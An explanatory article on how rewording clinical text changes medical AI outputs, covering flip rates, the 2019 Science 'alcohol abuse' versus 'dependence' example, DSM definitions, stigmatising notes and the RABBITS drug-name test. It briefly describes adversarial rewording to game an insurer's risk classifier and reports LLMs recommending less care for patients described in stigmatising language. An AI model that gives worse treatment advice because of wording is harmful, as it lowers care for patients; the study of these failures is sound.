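# How small changes of wording alter the output of medical AI

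## How medical AI reads text and what counts as a harmless rewording

Hospitals, clinicians and patients use several kinds of AI that take text as input. Some estimate a patient's risk from a doctor's notes, and others answer questions about symptoms or a scan. Any of them can give a different result when the same clinical facts are worded differently, a tendency called wording sensitivity.

Whether a changed result is a mistake depends on which words changed. "Dyspnoea" and "shortness of breath" mean the same symptom, so they ought to produce the same answer. Replacing "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" may change the meaning, because psychiatry long treated the two as separate diagnoses.

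### The systems and the people who act on them

A classifier for clinical notes turns free text into a score. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the University of Wisconsin's hospital uses to find inpatients who may be misusing opioids. The input is every note that staff file in the first 24 hours after a patient arrives. A language-processing program picks out the medical terms and replaces each with a code from a standard dictionary of medical concepts. A neural network then uses the codes to calculate a probability of opioid misuse. If the probability reaches 0.05, a clinician who opens the patient's chart sees an alert recommending a consultation with the addiction specialists.

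The clinician can dismiss an alert, but no alert appears for a patient who scores 0.04. A small change in the score near the cut-off therefore matters more than a large one elsewhere. In a trial covering 51,760 hospitalisations, 1.51% of patients received an addiction consultation while the tool was in use, compared with 1.35% before, according to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*.

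A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and it can answer questions and follow instructions. Its input may be a clinician's question, a patient's message or a vignette, which is a short written description of a patient for testing clinicians or models. Its output is also text, such as a diagnosis, advice or a choice among options. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs for triage, the decision on how urgently a patient needs care and where to get it. It asked three yes-or-no questions about each case: can the patient manage at home, does the patient need to see someone in person, and does the patient need a test or referral? A patient alone at home mostly cannot check the answers against an examination, as a clinician can.

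Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in text. A radiologist might supply a chest X-ray and ask whether the heart looks enlarged. These models make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of wording, because a researcher can keep the image fixed and change only the question.

### From words to numbers

All of these systems compute with numbers, so they must first convert text into numbers. In an LLM, this starts with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) points out that no vocabulary covers every word in clinical records. Most modern LLMs therefore split words into frequent fragments, a method that *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) describes as a way to handle both common and rare words. This method often keeps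 common words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens.

The pieces a tokeniser produces do not always match the word parts a doctor would recognise. A doctor reads "appendicitis" as the appendix plus "-itis", meaning inflammation. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of BERT, an early language model from Google, whose tokeniser split the word into "app", "end", "icit" and "is". The paper also notes that an odd-looking split is not necessarily a bad one.

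Each token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Successive layers of calculation then adjust each list based on the surrounding tokens, so "cold" in "cold hands" ends up with different numbers from "cold" in "caught a cold". A classifier uses the results to compute one probability, whereas an LLM computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next piece of text, and repeats. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use these probabilities directly, without having the model write an answer. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) ended each question with the cue "Answer:", compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to E, and took the letter with the highest probability as its answer.

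"Shortness of breath" and "dyspnoea" are therefore different inputs from the first step. The first is split into common words and the second probably into fragments, while the American spelling "dyspnea" may be split differently again. Training on medical text tends to bring the resulting numbers close together because the two terms appear in similar contexts, but this doesn't guarantee that they will lead to the same answer.

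The Wisconsin screener has extra protection against rewording because a dictionary of medical concepts groups synonyms under one code. Two wordings that share a code therefore reach the neural network as the same input. The codes can also preserve important distinctions, such as that between "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse", which have different codes. But Afshar and colleagues left the software's negation detector off because they considered it unnecessary for this use. A note that a patient denies heroin misuse can thus produce the same code as a note that a patient misuses heroin, and the network has to use the rest of their records to distinguish the two patients.

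### Staying the same and changing

A good system changes its answer when a change in the clinical facts changes the correct answer, but not when only the wording changes.

Testers of language software had both ideas well before medical LLMs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted them from software engineering and tried them on programs that judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. For example, a complaint about an airline is just as negative if the traveller is flying to Canada instead of Cuba. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive. Google's commercial tool failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

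The amount of text that changes in a rewording is a poor guide to whether the meaning changes. "Shortness of breath" and "dyspnoea", an example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed et al., 2026), share no words but mean the same thing, so replacing one with the other should not change a diagnosis. Replacing "patient has chest pain" with "patient denies chest pain" reverses the meaning by changing one word, and should change the diagnosis, at least where it depends on the pain. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that common software measures of similarity may rate the two chest-pain sentences as very close.

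A must-change test alters a clinical fact so that the correct answer changes too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a clinical evaluation that shares its main title with the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, a model had to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would make a different answer correct. For a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, the edit set the patient's weight to 100 kg, and the answer rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In another case, the edit turned a 24-year-old man into a 24-year-old woman, which did not change the answer. A must-change test therefore needs a reason to expect that altering the chosen fact will change the correct answer.

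Both tests are needed because a program that returned "pneumonia" for every patient would pass every rewording test. Real models show a milder form of the same fault. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. Each pair consists of an ordinary case and a near copy in which the evidence that distinguishes two similar diseases is changed to point to the other one. The strongest of the 17 LLMs tested did well on the ordinary cases but often repeated the same diagnosis for the altered copies. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the response missed the decisive symptom completely. A developer who made a model less sensitive to rewording could make this fault worse without noticing.

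### A scale of rewordings

A meaning-preserving rewrite is a new wording that leaves every clinical fact unchanged. When Alkaeed and colleagues had an LLM produce ten kinds of rewrite for medical questions, they forbade any change to numbers, units, negation, timing, left and right, severity or stage, drugs and doses. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) lists edits that are meant to change a case: negating, removing, inserting, intensifying, weakening or replacing a finding. For example, negation changes "fever present" to "no fever".

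Between those two lists lies a scale, running roughly from safe to unsafe.

| Kind of rewording | Example | When it stops being harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Exact synonym | "fever" / "pyrexia" | Hardly ever |
| Abbreviation | "myocardial infarction" / "MI" | When the short form has two meanings: "MS" can be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis |
| Clinical and lay terms | "cardiomegaly" / "enlarged heart" | When the everyday term covers more than one condition |
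| Sentence order | "He smokes and has a cough" / "He has a cough and smokes" | When the order tells the reader what happened first |
| Tone | "My stomach hurts" / "My stomach is killing me" | When the stronger wording implies worse pain |
| Near-synonym | "heroin misuse" / "history of heroin misuse" | Usually: one is current, the other may be past |

Researchers do not always place a pair correctly on this scale, and the error inflates their results or makes them harder to interpret. Alkaeed gives "auscultation" becoming "stethoscope" as a synonym swap, but the first is the act of listening to the body and the second is the instrument. The same paper mentions "sharp chest pain" against "chest discomfort" as a variation in phrasing. Doctors ask whether chest pain is sharp because the answer changes which causes are likely, so a model that responds differently to those two phrases may be correct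 to do so. Lay terms cause subtler problems. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of vision-language models, treats "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as equivalent. Most people would agree, but doctors also use "collapse" when part of a lung has lost its air without any leak around it, which is a different condition.

Changes in tone are the hardest to judge from the words alone. Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages to sound more emotional or more hesitant. They kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite, and found that the models' recommendations still changed. This is a good practical answer to the objection that the rewrite may have added new information, but not a complete one. As the researchers concede, an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. Moderate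 pain and severe pain, for example, can both justify a visit.

All of these changes are ordinary variation, which affects everyone who uses the system. They arise because people write about illness in a hurry, in a second language or in the habits of their own hospital. Alkaeed separates these natural changes from adversarial ones, which someone chooses to mislead the system, for instance by planting false medical advice in the text. An attacker can try a thousand phrasings and keep the one that works, so a successful attack shows that a phrasing that misleads the system exists, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary patient would use it.

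### Counting the changes

A flip is a change in the model's answer between the original text and a rewrite. The flip rate is the share of rewrites that produce a flip. Suppose an LLM reads a vignette about a woman with sudden breathlessness and answers "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. A researcher then submits ten rewrites that preserve the vignette's meaning. The model gives the same answer for eight of them and "pneumonia" for the other two, so the flip rate is 20%.

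In symbols, let $p$ be the original text, $V(p)$ the set of its rewrites and $M(p)$ the model's answer. Alkaeed and colleagues define the rate as

$$\text{flip rate}(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p' \in V(p)} \mathbf{1}\left[M(p) \neq M(p')\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise.

Now the researcher submits the original vignette ten more times, unchanged, and one of the ten answers is "pneumonia". This run-to-run variation occurs because LLMs commonly draw each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. Chance alone could therefore account for about half of the 20%. Ten runs are far too few to tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate, so real tests need many cases. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which removes this random draw.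 *PSF-Med* ran its local models at temperature zero.

The formula omits the correct answer by design. Accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change, because some turn from wrong to right as others turn from right to wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

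In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested both harmless rewording and a change in what the patient wanted. They gave 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran every version ten times. When the text was identical, the recommendation differed from the model's usual choice in 3% of runs. With paraphrases it differed in fewer than 9%, however heavily the researchers reworded the key phrases, and statistical tests could not distinguish the pooled paraphrases from repetition. The rate rose sharply, as it should, when the researchers reversed the patient's wishes. On this task, the three models came close to ignoring harmless rewording while still responding to a change that mattered. The result does not necessarily carry over to diagnosis, where one answer can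 be plainly wrong.

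## Alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence: the 2019 example and what the terms mean

In March 2019, the journal *Science* printed two versions of a patient's note with opposite risk scores. The first mentions "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" and is labeled high risk for opioid abuse. The second mentions "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence" and is labeled low risk. The rest of the note is the same.

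Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, used this pair of terms as an example of a deliberate attack. They were mainly worried about insurance. American insurers use software to check claims, so doctors and hospitals have a financial reason to find out which inputs it approves. The article also describes a hypothetical doctor with a more sympathetic motive. Insurers had begun refusing opioid prescriptions because of risk scores, and she is certain that her patient desperately needs the drug. She could type specific phrases into the record to guarantee approval.

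### A hypothetical algorithm

Finlayson and colleagues call the opioid risk algorithm "hypothetical", so no real program produced the two scores. Readers can easily miss this because the same figure also shows a real experiment, in which an image classifier rated a photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a calculated pattern of noise too faint for a person to see, the classifier rated the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

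The article supports its text example by citing Li, Ji and colleagues' *TextBugger* (2018), which is not about medicine. Li and colleagues tested programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and programs that detect toxic comments. Small edits changed the verdicts of commercial services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, but had little effect on human understanding. This makes a flip in an opioid score believable, since a risk classifier also sorts texts into categories. It doesn't show how often a flip would happen in a hospital, or which words would cause it.

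The example also changes two terms at once. Even if a real algorithm had produced the scores, nobody could tell whether "lumbago" or "dependence" had lowered the risk, or whether both were needed. An experimenter would need four notes to find out: the two in the figure, one that combines "lumbago" with "abuse", and one that combines "back pain" with "dependence". If both notes with "lumbago" scored low and both with "back pain" scored high, the alcohol terms would have made no difference.

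"Lumbago" is an old word for pain in the lower back, so it is slightly more specific than "back pain". There is no obvious reason this difference should change a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors choose between the two terms largely out of habit, so this half of the change could easily occur without an attacker. The noise added to the mole image, by contrast, had almost no chance of arising by accident.

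From 1980 to 2013, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis treated "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" as two disorders. Finlayson and colleagues describe the technique as replacing words with "carefully selected synonyms", and their caption presents it as possible without openly fraudulent misrepresentation. In this example, both descriptions require the two terms to mean the same thing.

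### Two diagnoses that became one

The American Psychiatric Association publishes this manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its fourth edition, DSM-IV, came out in 1994 and listed four criteria for alcohol abuse and seven for alcohol dependence. A patient had alcohol abuse if they met at least one abuse criterion within 12 months, and alcohol dependence if they met at least three dependence criteria within 12 months.

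The fifth edition, DSM-5, replaced both diagnoses in May 2013 with a single one, alcohol use disorder. A diagnosis requires at least two of 11 criteria within 12 months. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five make it moderate, and six or more make it severe. The table below condenses the plain-language list in the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism's *Alcohol Use Disorder* (2016).

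| In the past year, the patient... | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| often neglected home, work or school because of drinking | Abuse | Counts |
| more than once took physical risks, such as driving, during or after drinking | Abuse | Counts |
| more than once had legal problems because of drinking | Abuse | Dropped |
| kept drinking despite trouble with family or friends | Abuse | Counts |
| needed much more alcohol for the same effect (tolerance) | Dependence | Counts |
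| had withdrawal symptoms, such as shaking or sweating | Dependence | Counts |
| drank more, or for longer, than intended | Dependence | Counts |
| more than once wanted or tried to cut down, but couldn't | Dependence | Counts |
| spent a lot of time drinking or recovering from it | Dependence | Counts |
| gave up or cut back on important or enjoyable activities in order to drink | Dependence | Counts |
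| kept drinking despite depression, anxiety, another health problem or a blackout | Dependence | Counts |
| wanted a drink so badly that they couldn't think of anything else (craving) | Absent | Added |

DSM-IV also ranked dependence above abuse, so if a patient met the criteria for both, the doctor diagnosed only dependence. According to *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, defenders of the abuse diagnosis generally justified it as a mild form of dependence or a condition that increased the risk of dependence. Research supported the dependence diagnosis well. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* (2013), written by members of the committee that revised the criteria, reported that it was highly reliable and matched other signs of a serious problem, such as heavier consumption, impaired functioning and the presence of other disorders.

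"Dependence" therefore tends to describe a sicker patient than "abuse" does, yet the score in the *Science* figure falls from high to low when "dependence" replaces "abuse". A more serious alcohol problem is no reason to think that a patient is less likely to misuse opioids, so the low score would be an error even though the two terms differ in meaning. The pair makes a poor invariance test because the score could reasonably rise, but it makes a reasonable directional expectation test because the score should not fall. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word could fail the directional test if "abuse" appeared near opioid problems more often than "dependence" did in its training notes.

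The ranking was less reliable than it looked, which is one reason the committee abolished it. The committee reviewed 39 articles covering more than 200,000 participants and found that the criteria for the two disorders were mixed together across the whole range of severity. All of them except legal problems seemed to measure one underlying condition. Some abuse criteria, such as failing to meet major responsibilities, indicate severe problems, so someone with abuse could be worse off than someone with dependence. But everyone with dependence met at least three criteria, while nearly half of those with abuse met only one, most often the criterion about physical risks. The ranking probably still holds on average, so a large fall in the risk score is implausible.

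Doctors also use "dependence" to mean the body's adaptation to a substance, shown by tolerance and withdrawal. A patient could receive the DSM-IV diagnosis of dependence with neither of these, because any three of the seven criteria were enough. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* notes that the change in DSM-5 further separated the old diagnosis from this physical condition. A doctor who writes "alcohol dependence" in a hospital note may mainly want to warn colleagues that the patient could go into withdrawal, which "alcohol abuse" wouldn't convey.

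### The codes that still separate them

Both terms stayed in medical records after DSM-5 merged the two diagnoses, because hospitals also record diagnoses with codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the tenth edition, ICD-10, F10.1 means harmful use of alcohol and F10.2 means alcohol dependence syndrome. The American version, ICD-10-CM, calls F10.1 "alcohol abuse" and F10.2 "alcohol dependence". The newest edition, ICD-11, uses 6C40.1 for a harmful pattern of alcohol use and 6C40.2 for alcohol dependence. *Molecular genetics of cocaine use disorders in humans* notes that ICD-11 keeps dependence as its main diagnosis for substance problems.

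Harmful use in ICD-10 only approximately matches alcohol abuse in DSM-IV. It requires drinking to have damaged the patient's physical or mental health. A man whose only problem is that he drives after drinking would meet the DSM-IV criteria for alcohol abuse but not the ICD-10 criteria for harmful use.

American doctors who follow DSM-5 still need an ICD-10-CM code for the record. They code mild alcohol use disorder as alcohol abuse, and moderate or severe disorder as alcohol dependence. This keeps the boundary between the two terms roughly where it was. *Genetics of substance use disorders* cites research in which four or more DSM-5 criteria, the threshold for moderate disorder, corresponded best to the old diagnosis of alcohol dependence. An American record from 2026 can therefore contain either term, and if the term comes from the code, it still indicates severity.

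### One patient under both manuals

Suppose a 50-year-old roofer sees his doctor about back pain, and the doctor asks about his drinking over the past year. Any diagnosis of alcohol abuse or dependence depends on what he reports.

| What he reports | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| He drove home after drinking several times. | Alcohol abuse (1 abuse criterion) | No disorder (1 criterion) |
| He also kept drinking although it caused fights with his wife. | Alcohol abuse (2 abuse criteria) | Mild alcohol use disorder (2 criteria) |
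| He also needs much more alcohol than before, shakes when it wears off, and has repeatedly failed to cut down. | Alcohol dependence (3 dependence criteria) | Moderate alcohol use disorder (5 criteria) |

If the roofer reports only the driving and the fights, a note that he has "alcohol dependence" is false under DSM-IV and leads to the wrong code under ICD-10-CM. It may also make a hospital prepare for withdrawal symptoms he has never had. If he reports everything in the table, "alcohol abuse" understates his condition. "Alcohol use disorder" is correct in both cases, but omits the severity unless the doctor adds "mild" or "moderate".

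The committee disliked the old boundary because it left some patients without a diagnosis. If the roofer instead needs more alcohol than before and can't cut down, but has no other problems, he meets two dependence criteria and no abuse criteria, so he has no diagnosis under DSM-IV. Researchers called such patients "diagnostic orphans". Under DSM-5, the roofer has mild alcohol use disorder.

Swapping "abuse" and "dependence" is harmless when the note also describes the driving, the fights, the shaking and the failed attempts to cut down, because a reader can work out the diagnosis from those facts. It is also harmless when both diagnoses call for the same action, for example if a program only reminds doctors to ask about alcohol before they prescribe opioids. The line printed in *Science* contains no such details, and the program has to estimate a degree of risk. The term is the line's only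 information about the patient's drinking, so changing it changes the clinical content.

The choice of manual also changes real patients' diagnoses. *Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria for alcohol use disorders* applied both manuals to 304 primary care patients of the US veterans' health service who often drank heavily and had enrolled in a trial. Under both manuals, 222 had an alcohol disorder and 42 had none. Another 39 had a disorder only under DSM-5, and one had a disorder only under DSM-IV. The two manuals therefore gave different results for 40 patients, or 13%. That share could differ among patients who drink less, but whether a doctor records an alcohol disorder at all can depend on which manual was in use when they wrote the note.

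Many clinicians probably don't have either manual in mind when they write "abuse". In *Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma*, 81.1% of the health professionals in the control group agreed that "substance abuse" was an appropriate term in a clinical setting. A model often can't determine whether a note that mentions "alcohol abuse" refers to the DSM-IV diagnosis, repeats the wording of an ICD-10-CM code, or just means that the patient drinks too much.

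### How clinicians respond to "substance abuser"

"Abuse" also suggests that the patient has done something wrong. The new name in DSM-5 was part of a wider effort to replace such language, as Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*. Experiments with clinicians help show whether the word itself influences judgement.

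*Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?* (Kelly and Westerhoff, 2010) reports an experiment with 516 clinicians recruited at two mental health conferences, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. Each clinician read one of two short descriptions, assigned at random, of a man with drug and alcohol problems. The descriptions were identical except that one called him "a substance abuser" and the other described him as "having a substance use disorder". The clinicians then rated how far they agreed with statements about him.

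Reading "substance abuser" made clinicians agree more strongly that the man was to blame and deserved punishment. One statement on the blame and punishment scale, which the Recovery Research Institute quotes in *The real stigma of substance use disorders*, proposed "some kind of jail sentence to serve as a wake-up call". The researchers found no difference on the other two scales, about whether he was a threat to society and whether he needed treatment. The treatment scale was the least consistent of the three, so it could have missed a small effect.

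Kelly, Dow and Westerhoff found much larger differences in a survey of 314 people, also published in 2010. Participants compared two people who were using drugs and alcohol, one called a "substance abuser" and the other described as having a "substance use disorder". They thought the "abuser" was less likely to benefit from treatment, more likely to benefit from punishment and more to blame. The Recovery Research Institute, some of whose researchers worked on both studies, concludes that trained clinicians are less susceptible to the terms than people outside the field, but the difference between the two studies is only weak evidence for this. Half of the survey participants worked in health care, and every participant saw both terms side by side, which made the contrast obvious. The clinicians at the conferences each saw only one term.

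Questionnaires also give people time to choose a respectable answer. *Abusing Addiction* (2018) therefore used a Go/No-Go Association Task, which measures how accurately people pair a term with good or bad words under time pressure. Participants had significantly more negative automatic attitudes toward "substance abuser" than toward "person with substance use disorder".

None of these experiments measured what clinicians would do for a patient. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, came closer by having 366 medical students from three schools in the Chicago area choose treatments for a fictional patient in opioid withdrawal. Each student read either a neutral or a stigmatising description, assigned at random. Students who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatment on average.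 The effect was small. The wording explained about 1.3% of the variation in the students' scores, compared with about 3.3% for how much they had learned about addiction. The experiment compared two whole descriptions, so it cannot isolate the effect of "abuse" or any other single word.

These results make it harder to use clinicians as the standard for a model. If a model recommends worse treatment when a note contains "abuser", it may be reproducing a pattern among doctors. The recommendation would still be an error, because the word reflects the writer's attitude and is not evidence about which treatment works.

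### Language models and stigmatising notes

The real notes that medical AI systems read will often contain stigmatising language. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* describes an analysis of more than 500,000 notes about patients with substance use disorder at one American health system. These patients were likely to have at least one note with such language.

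In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, respond to stigmatising language. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis of the liver and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. They also wrote up to 21 stigmatising replacements for words, phrases or sentences in each note. Some replacements cast doubt on the patient, for example by changing "has" to "claims to have". Others blamed the patient for missing treatment or described them in a demeaning way. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 128 versions of each text.

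In the neutral version of the cirrhosis note, the patient has "cirrhosis related to alcohol use disorder", and in the stigmatising version he has "cirrhosis from alcohol abuse". His legs are badly swollen, and he wants to go into hospital to have the excess fluid removed and to see specialists about a liver transplant. The model had to choose one of four plans. The least intensive was only to remind him to follow his treatment, and it scored 0 points. Adding either hospital admission or a transplant referral scored 50, and adding both scored 100.

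Stigmatising language shifted all nine models towards recommending less intensive care. A single stigmatising sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia was most affected because no laboratory test can confirm it, so a model has less objective evidence to weigh against the doubt.

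The models also completed a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to a patient, such as empathy and respect. Their answers became less favourable in every condition. This is weaker evidence than the treatment choices, because an LLM that gives a low respect rating may only be predicting how a clinician who wrote such a note would answer. One question is about how likely the patient is to "abuse drugs, including alcohol", so the answer could partly reflect the repeated word.

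Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shown the most bias in each condition. Having the model reason longer before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it, and helped much less when the note contained many stigmatising passages. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language was less effective than longer reasoning.

The researchers attribute the changes entirely to wording, because laboratory results and other measurements were identical in both versions. But some of the replacements also changed clinical information. The stigmatising version of the sickle cell note replaces the neutral "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" with "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". In the cirrhosis note, which describes 18 months without alcohol, "has remained abstinent" becomes "claims to have remained abstinent". A doctor might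 reasonably want to verify this before recommending a transplant, although the transplant evaluation also includes checking it.

Other replacements cannot justify less care even if they carry information. The patient with cirrhosis "appears fatigued" in the neutral note and is "fatigued and irritable" in the stigmatising one. Irritability can be an early sign that liver failure is affecting the brain, which is a reason for more care. His swelling and blood results are equally bad in both notes. The fall in treatment scores is therefore probably mostly an error, but the experiment cannot show how much of it was legitimate.

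It also cannot show what "alcohol abuse" contributed, because the results do not separate that replacement from the other 20. Even a separate result would compare "abuse" with "use disorder", whereas the *Science* figure compares "abuse" with "dependence". No known test from 2025 or 2026 swaps only these alcohol terms in an otherwise identical note and gives it to an LLM. Such a test would need two kinds of note. In notes that list every criterion the patient meets, all three terms should lead to the same answer. In notes where the term is the only information about the patient's drinking, "dependence" could reasonably lead to a higher risk score than "abuse", but should not lead to a lower one.

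## Brand and generic drug names

"Zoloft" and "sertraline" refer to the same antidepressant. Sertraline is the generic name for the active substance, whoever makes it, and Zoloft is one manufacturer's brand name. Public drug vocabularies list such pairs. RxNorm, published by the US National Library of Medicine, links brand names to their ingredients. The match is therefore not open to argument, as it can be among psychiatrists for "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence". This makes drug names among the cleanest synonym tests in medicine.

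The swap is also common in practice. Patients often write "Advil" or "Tylenol" where an exam question would have "ibuprofen" or "acetaminophen". Doctors' habits vary by country. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024), which uses Canadian data, notes that prescribers typically write brand names. Australia switched to prescribing by active ingredient in 2021, according to Australian Pharmacist's *The Y to Z’s of drug names*.

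### One question with two names

A test might include the question, "A woman takes sertraline for depression. Which of these drugs must she not take with it?" The options are phenelzine, amoxicillin, loratadine and omeprazole. The correct answer is phenelzine, an older antidepressant that can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin when taken with sertraline. A second version of the question is identical except that "Zoloft" replaces "sertraline".

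| Answer with "sertraline" | Answer with "Zoloft" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Phenelzine | Phenelzine | No flip, and both answers are right |
| Phenelzine | Omeprazole | A flip: the model did not apply the correct answer to the brand name |
| Omeprazole | Phenelzine | A flip that raises accuracy but is just as inconsistent |
| Omeprazole | Omeprazole | No flip, but the model is wrong under both names |
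| Omeprazole | Loratadine | A flip that leaves accuracy unchanged |

A model can answer a question correctly under both the brand and generic names without recognising both. Phenelzine reacts badly with so many drugs that a model could choose it as the answer to a question about Zoloft without recognising that name. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of guessing by replacing the drug names in 626 questions with descriptions of the drugs. Llama-3.1-70B, an LLM from Meta, chose the right answer 85.3% of the time, but it both identified the drug and answered correctly only 20.1% of the time.

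If a model answers correctly when a question names sertraline but incorrectly when the same question names Zoloft, the researcher can ask it separately for the active substance in Zoloft. A correct reply means that the model had learned that Zoloft is sertraline but did not use that fact, while a wrong reply means that it never learned it. The researcher should submit each version of the question several times to rule out run-to-run variation.

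### How RABBITS swapped the names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in hundreds of real exam questions. They called the resulting test RABBITS.

They began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm. Some brand names are ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", so the researchers removed them. They then had a program replace names in the exam questions, and two physicians read the results. Many pairs that were correct in RxNorm turned out to be wrong in a sentence:

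- A brand name can cover a combination of drugs, while the generic name covers only one of them. The program also produced the muddled "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole" by replacing half of a combination.
- A brand name can belong to one formulation. Some questions about a drug given into a vein ended up with the brand name of a cream.
- Some generic names also refer to substances in the body or in food, such as insulin, calcium and caffeine. A blood calcium result does not mean that the patient takes a calcium product.
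- Some brands are for animals.

A brand name can indicate a drug's dose and purpose as well as its active ingredient. Proscar and Propecia both contain finasteride, but Proscar is a 5 mg tablet for an enlarged prostate and Propecia is a 1 mg tablet for hair loss. Replacing "Propecia" with "finasteride" therefore removes information about dose and purpose, and the reverse change adds it.

The researchers used GPT-4o to filter out additional unsuitable brands. A physician then chose one brand for each generic name, which left 525 pairs. After a second round of replacements, the two physicians removed any question that had become ambiguous or inconsistent. The final test had 378 questions from MedQA, which draws on American medical licensing exams, and 348 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams.

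These exams overwhelmingly use generic names. The program found 1,442 places to replace a generic name with a brand name, and only 29 to do the reverse. Gallifant and colleagues therefore reported accuracy only for the generic-to-brand swap, and RABBITS cannot show whether switching from brand to generic names would raise or lower a model's accuracy.

### How accuracy changed

Of 23 models tested in 2024, 21 were less accurate with brand names than with generic names. The average loss was about 4 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

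| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 | 53.4 | 72.4 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 | 73.0 | 68.1 | 73.9 |

Llama-3-70B got 40 fewer of the 348 MedMCQA questions right, so at least 40 answers went from right to wrong, and probably more, because some wrong answers may have become right. On MedQA it got only nine fewer right, which could be chance. The decline in 21 of 23 models is much less likely to be chance, but all the models answered the same questions, so a few awkward replacements could have lowered many of their scores.

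Some of the results for commercial models look suspicious. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 97.3% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model. This suggests a problem in how the researchers ran or scored these models. The open models are a safer basis for conclusions. Every open model with at least 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lost accuracy.

### Memorised questions or unfamiliar names

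Gallifant and colleagues tested whether the models had never learned the brand names, which would be the simplest explanation. Their multiple-choice questions asked for a brand-name drug's generic name, or the reverse. The larger models scored above 97%, so most of them had learned the pairs.

The researchers suspected that the models had memorised exam questions. Training text comes largely from the internet, where many exam questions are available with their answers. A model that has seen a question may reproduce the answer without working it out, and using a different name for the drug could disrupt that recall.

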